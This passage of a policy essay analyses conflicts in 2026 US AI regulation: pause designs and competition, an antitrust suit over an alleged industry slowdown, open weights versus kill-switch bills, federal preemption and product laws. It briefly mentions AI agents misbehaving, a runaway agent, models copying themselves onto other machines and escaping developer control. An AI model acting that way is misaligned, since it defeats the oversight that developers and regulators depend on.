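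Those three have an obvious interest in catching up. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has less to gain. He warned that after powerful firms take control of a market, their rivals can only sell themselves or go out of business.

Whether he is right depends on what the companies stop doing. Suppose a pause lasts a year and a rival starts six months behind. If nothing else changes, three versions of the pause have very different results:

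| What the pause forbids | The rival's position after a year |
|---|---|
| All training of new models, by anyone | Still six months behind |
| Training any model better than today's best | Level with the leaders after six months |
| Releasing better models, while training and internal use continue | At least six months behind, and further if the leaders' unreleased models speed up their research |

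A ceiling therefore helps smaller firms, at least in the quality of their models. The other two versions help the leaders. Musk's suggestion, to withhold new capabilities from the public while research continued, would protect them best. Susan Rice, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, proposed that the United States and China agree to stop training and releasing new models until both could ensure that people would stay in control. Her freeze could also protect OpenAI, though nobody has suggested that this is her aim.

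Rules that apply equally to all firms can still favour large ones, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and audits cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Exempting small developers helps, but a company just above the exemption threshold still faces the full cost.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini took the complaint about collusion to court. They filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in the Northern District of California on 18 September (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to offer customers less, and this includes software firms agreeing to improve their products more slowly.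 The lawsuit says the four firms made such an agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the others endorsed it, and that this made the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

The plaintiffs are not against safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law.

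The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and the public evidence for one looks thin. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making commitments like Anthropic's. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, which is different from promising to train more slowly. OpenAI paused training later that month, but after its own agents had misbehaved. However, Amodei himself saw the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies have certain conversations about safety. Even if the plaintiffs lose, lawyers may now tell companies to avoid such conversations.

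The conflict comes from letting the leading firms choose the terms of a pause. It doesn't follow from the goal of the limits agenda, which is that nobody should build systems people can't control. That goal doesn't depend on which company is ahead when development stops. A government could run the pause instead. It would set a capability ceiling for every company, including for models used only inside a company. It would publish the test for lifting the ceiling, let any developer take the test, and pay for small developers to do so. Competition officials would attend meetings between companies, where nobody could discuss prices, customers or launch dates. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the competition authorities monitor.

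A publicly run pause needs a government that wants one and that the companies don't control. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with the FTC's chairman as a vice-chair. According to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Clayton promised an assessment of risks and opportunities within 120 days. A month earlier Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a hoax. The force could supervise a pause, but it could also reward companies that please the president.

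### Open models

When a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model. There are good human-centred reasons to publish. Researchers can look for bias without the company's permission, a hospital or small firm can avoid depending on OpenAI or Google, and a government can adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect. The limits side objects that nobody can take the weights back. People who download them can remove the safeguards, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines.

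Recent bills expose this conflict, although their sponsors may not have intended it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Lau and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes it as one of several proposals for testing the most powerful systems before release or ensuring they can be shut down. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a powerful model, they could not lawfully publish its weights. Such a law would effectively ban open models above its threshold, even if it never mentioned them.

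Exempting open models would not work either. If Bellamy is right about a six-month gap, a capability that the law stops Anthropic from releasing could be free to download about six months after the best closed model reached it. Limiting only closed models would then mostly change who offers the dangerous capability.

This conflict comes partly from the goals themselves. If a model is so dangerous that someone must be able to withdraw it, people cannot also have unrestricted access to it. The Pro-Human coalition, which promises to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", still faces this problem, because its members may find that a sufficiently capable system cannot be both safe and fully open.

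But few models are likely to be that dangerous, and a good rule would not restrict the rest. Developers could publish any model that passed tests for specified dangers, such as helping with biological weapons or copying itself onto other machines. If a model failed, outside researchers could still study it on secure computers run by a university or public laboratory, and would have the right to publish their findings about bias or labour. Small firms could use it through a supervised service at a regulated price. They would lose the freedom to change the model as they liked, but they would not depend entirely on its maker's goodwill. The rule would also need to set a date for officials to review the tests, so that fears from 2026 don't keep an outdated model restricted in 2036.

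### Frontier rules in exchange for state laws

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered supporters of limits regular audits of the largest developers, which California's SB 53 does not require. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would have checked these developers every six months, with full access to records and staff, and that a company could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop models.

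*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the freeze would cover California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and parts of its law on watermarks for synthetic media. The *Stochastic Parrots* group had asked for both kinds of rule. The draft would thus have secured safety audits partly by freezing human-centred laws.

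The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would have left most state laws on present harms in place, because states could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. But *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO all criticised the draft's preemption clause. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two main supporters Hendrix names are technology trade associations.

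Later proposals changed the terms several times:

| Proposal | What it would take from the states | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz's moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | No federal safety rules |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, audits every six months, daily penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Risk plans, incident reports, outside review |
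| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some AI laws, including SB 53 | Registered evaluators, 72-hour reports of imminent risks |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Wider incident reports, audits of recursive self-improvement |

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, expressly protects state rules for minors and for companies that use AI built by others. It would mainly prevent states from adding to duties like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. So by the autumn, preemption threatened the limits agenda's state laws more directly than state laws on chatbots or hiring.

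That may explain why safety campaigners reacted so sharply to a draft bill that Anthropic privately circulated in October and Politico obtained. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, said this could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic then said it would change the wording on preemption and reconsider the thresholds.

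This episode is better evidence of regulatory capture than Amodei's essay. An appeal to slow down would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, whereas this draft would have replaced a state law the company must obey with a federal one it had helped to write, just as it was about to sell shares to the public. The episode also shows that critics can resist capture once they see the draft. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, known as *floor preemption*. Obernolte had not agreed to the revision by 1 December.

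Limits on frontier models do not require preemption of state AI laws, since a national ceiling on dangerous capabilities works whether or not California also regulates chatbots. But industry and many Republicans want preemption in exchange for supporting a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that overriding such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), nearly all of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Complying with many different laws is a real cost, but most of those laws do not impose duties on frontier developers.

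A federal floor, which states could exceed, removes most of the conflict, but someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a federal law requires confidential reports of incidents within three days, and a state requires public reports within fifteen. The federal rule is better for an official trying to contain a runaway agent, and the state's is better for a victim who wants to sue. Congress could avoid the comparison by keeping both duties in force unless a company cannot comply with both.

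Supporters of limits may not get a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter laws. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump would have to sign the bill. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, responding to a Democratic framework that omitted preemption, said there would be no effective compromise without it. If he is right, supporters of limits will eventually have to choose between a federal law that overrides their allies' state laws and no federal law.

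### Products already on sale

A pause in training would leave every existing product in use. ChatGPT would still be talking to people who are thinking about suicide, and Workday's software would still be screening applicants. Such products might even spread faster, because companies that can't build a better model have more reason to sell the one they have. A pause might also make the products safer if engineers who would have been training a successor repaired them instead, but a simple pause wouldn't require companies to make those repairs.

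Laws on products have the opposite gap. In September 2026 Newsom signed the law against AI-only firing and SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to have crisis procedures, parental controls and outside audits of child safety. Neither law stops a company from training a model that nobody can control.

Supporters can want both kinds of rule, so this conflict comes from the choice of policy and a shortage of time. One remedy is to put both duties in the same law, as Fiefia tried to do in Utah. Another would let a company end its pause and train a larger model only after showing that it had investigated reports of serious harm from its existing products, fixed the faults it found and passed its audits. The company would then lose money by ignoring a dangerous chatbot, and people could see a use for the pause. Florida has sought something related in court, asking to bar OpenAI from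 developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

The law would have drawbacks for people who care most about loss of control. If a company failed an audit of its chatbot, the law would delay a new model that might be quite safe, and officials would have to judge two unrelated things before permitting training. A company could also pass the chatbot audit easily and treat that as evidence that its next model was under control. The two approvals would have to remain separate, and failing either one would have to be enough to stop the training.

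Both kinds of rule need competent inspectors. California has begun to provide for them with SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up certification for independent AI evaluators and a register of auditors. In Congress, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. Auditors who know how to obtain a company's records could examine a hiring tool one month and the security of a training run the next, though the second job needs rarer skills. If one agency employed them all, a crisis at a frontier laboratory would take inspectors away from chatbots and hiring software. A law could prevent this by reserving part of the budget for each kind of inspection.
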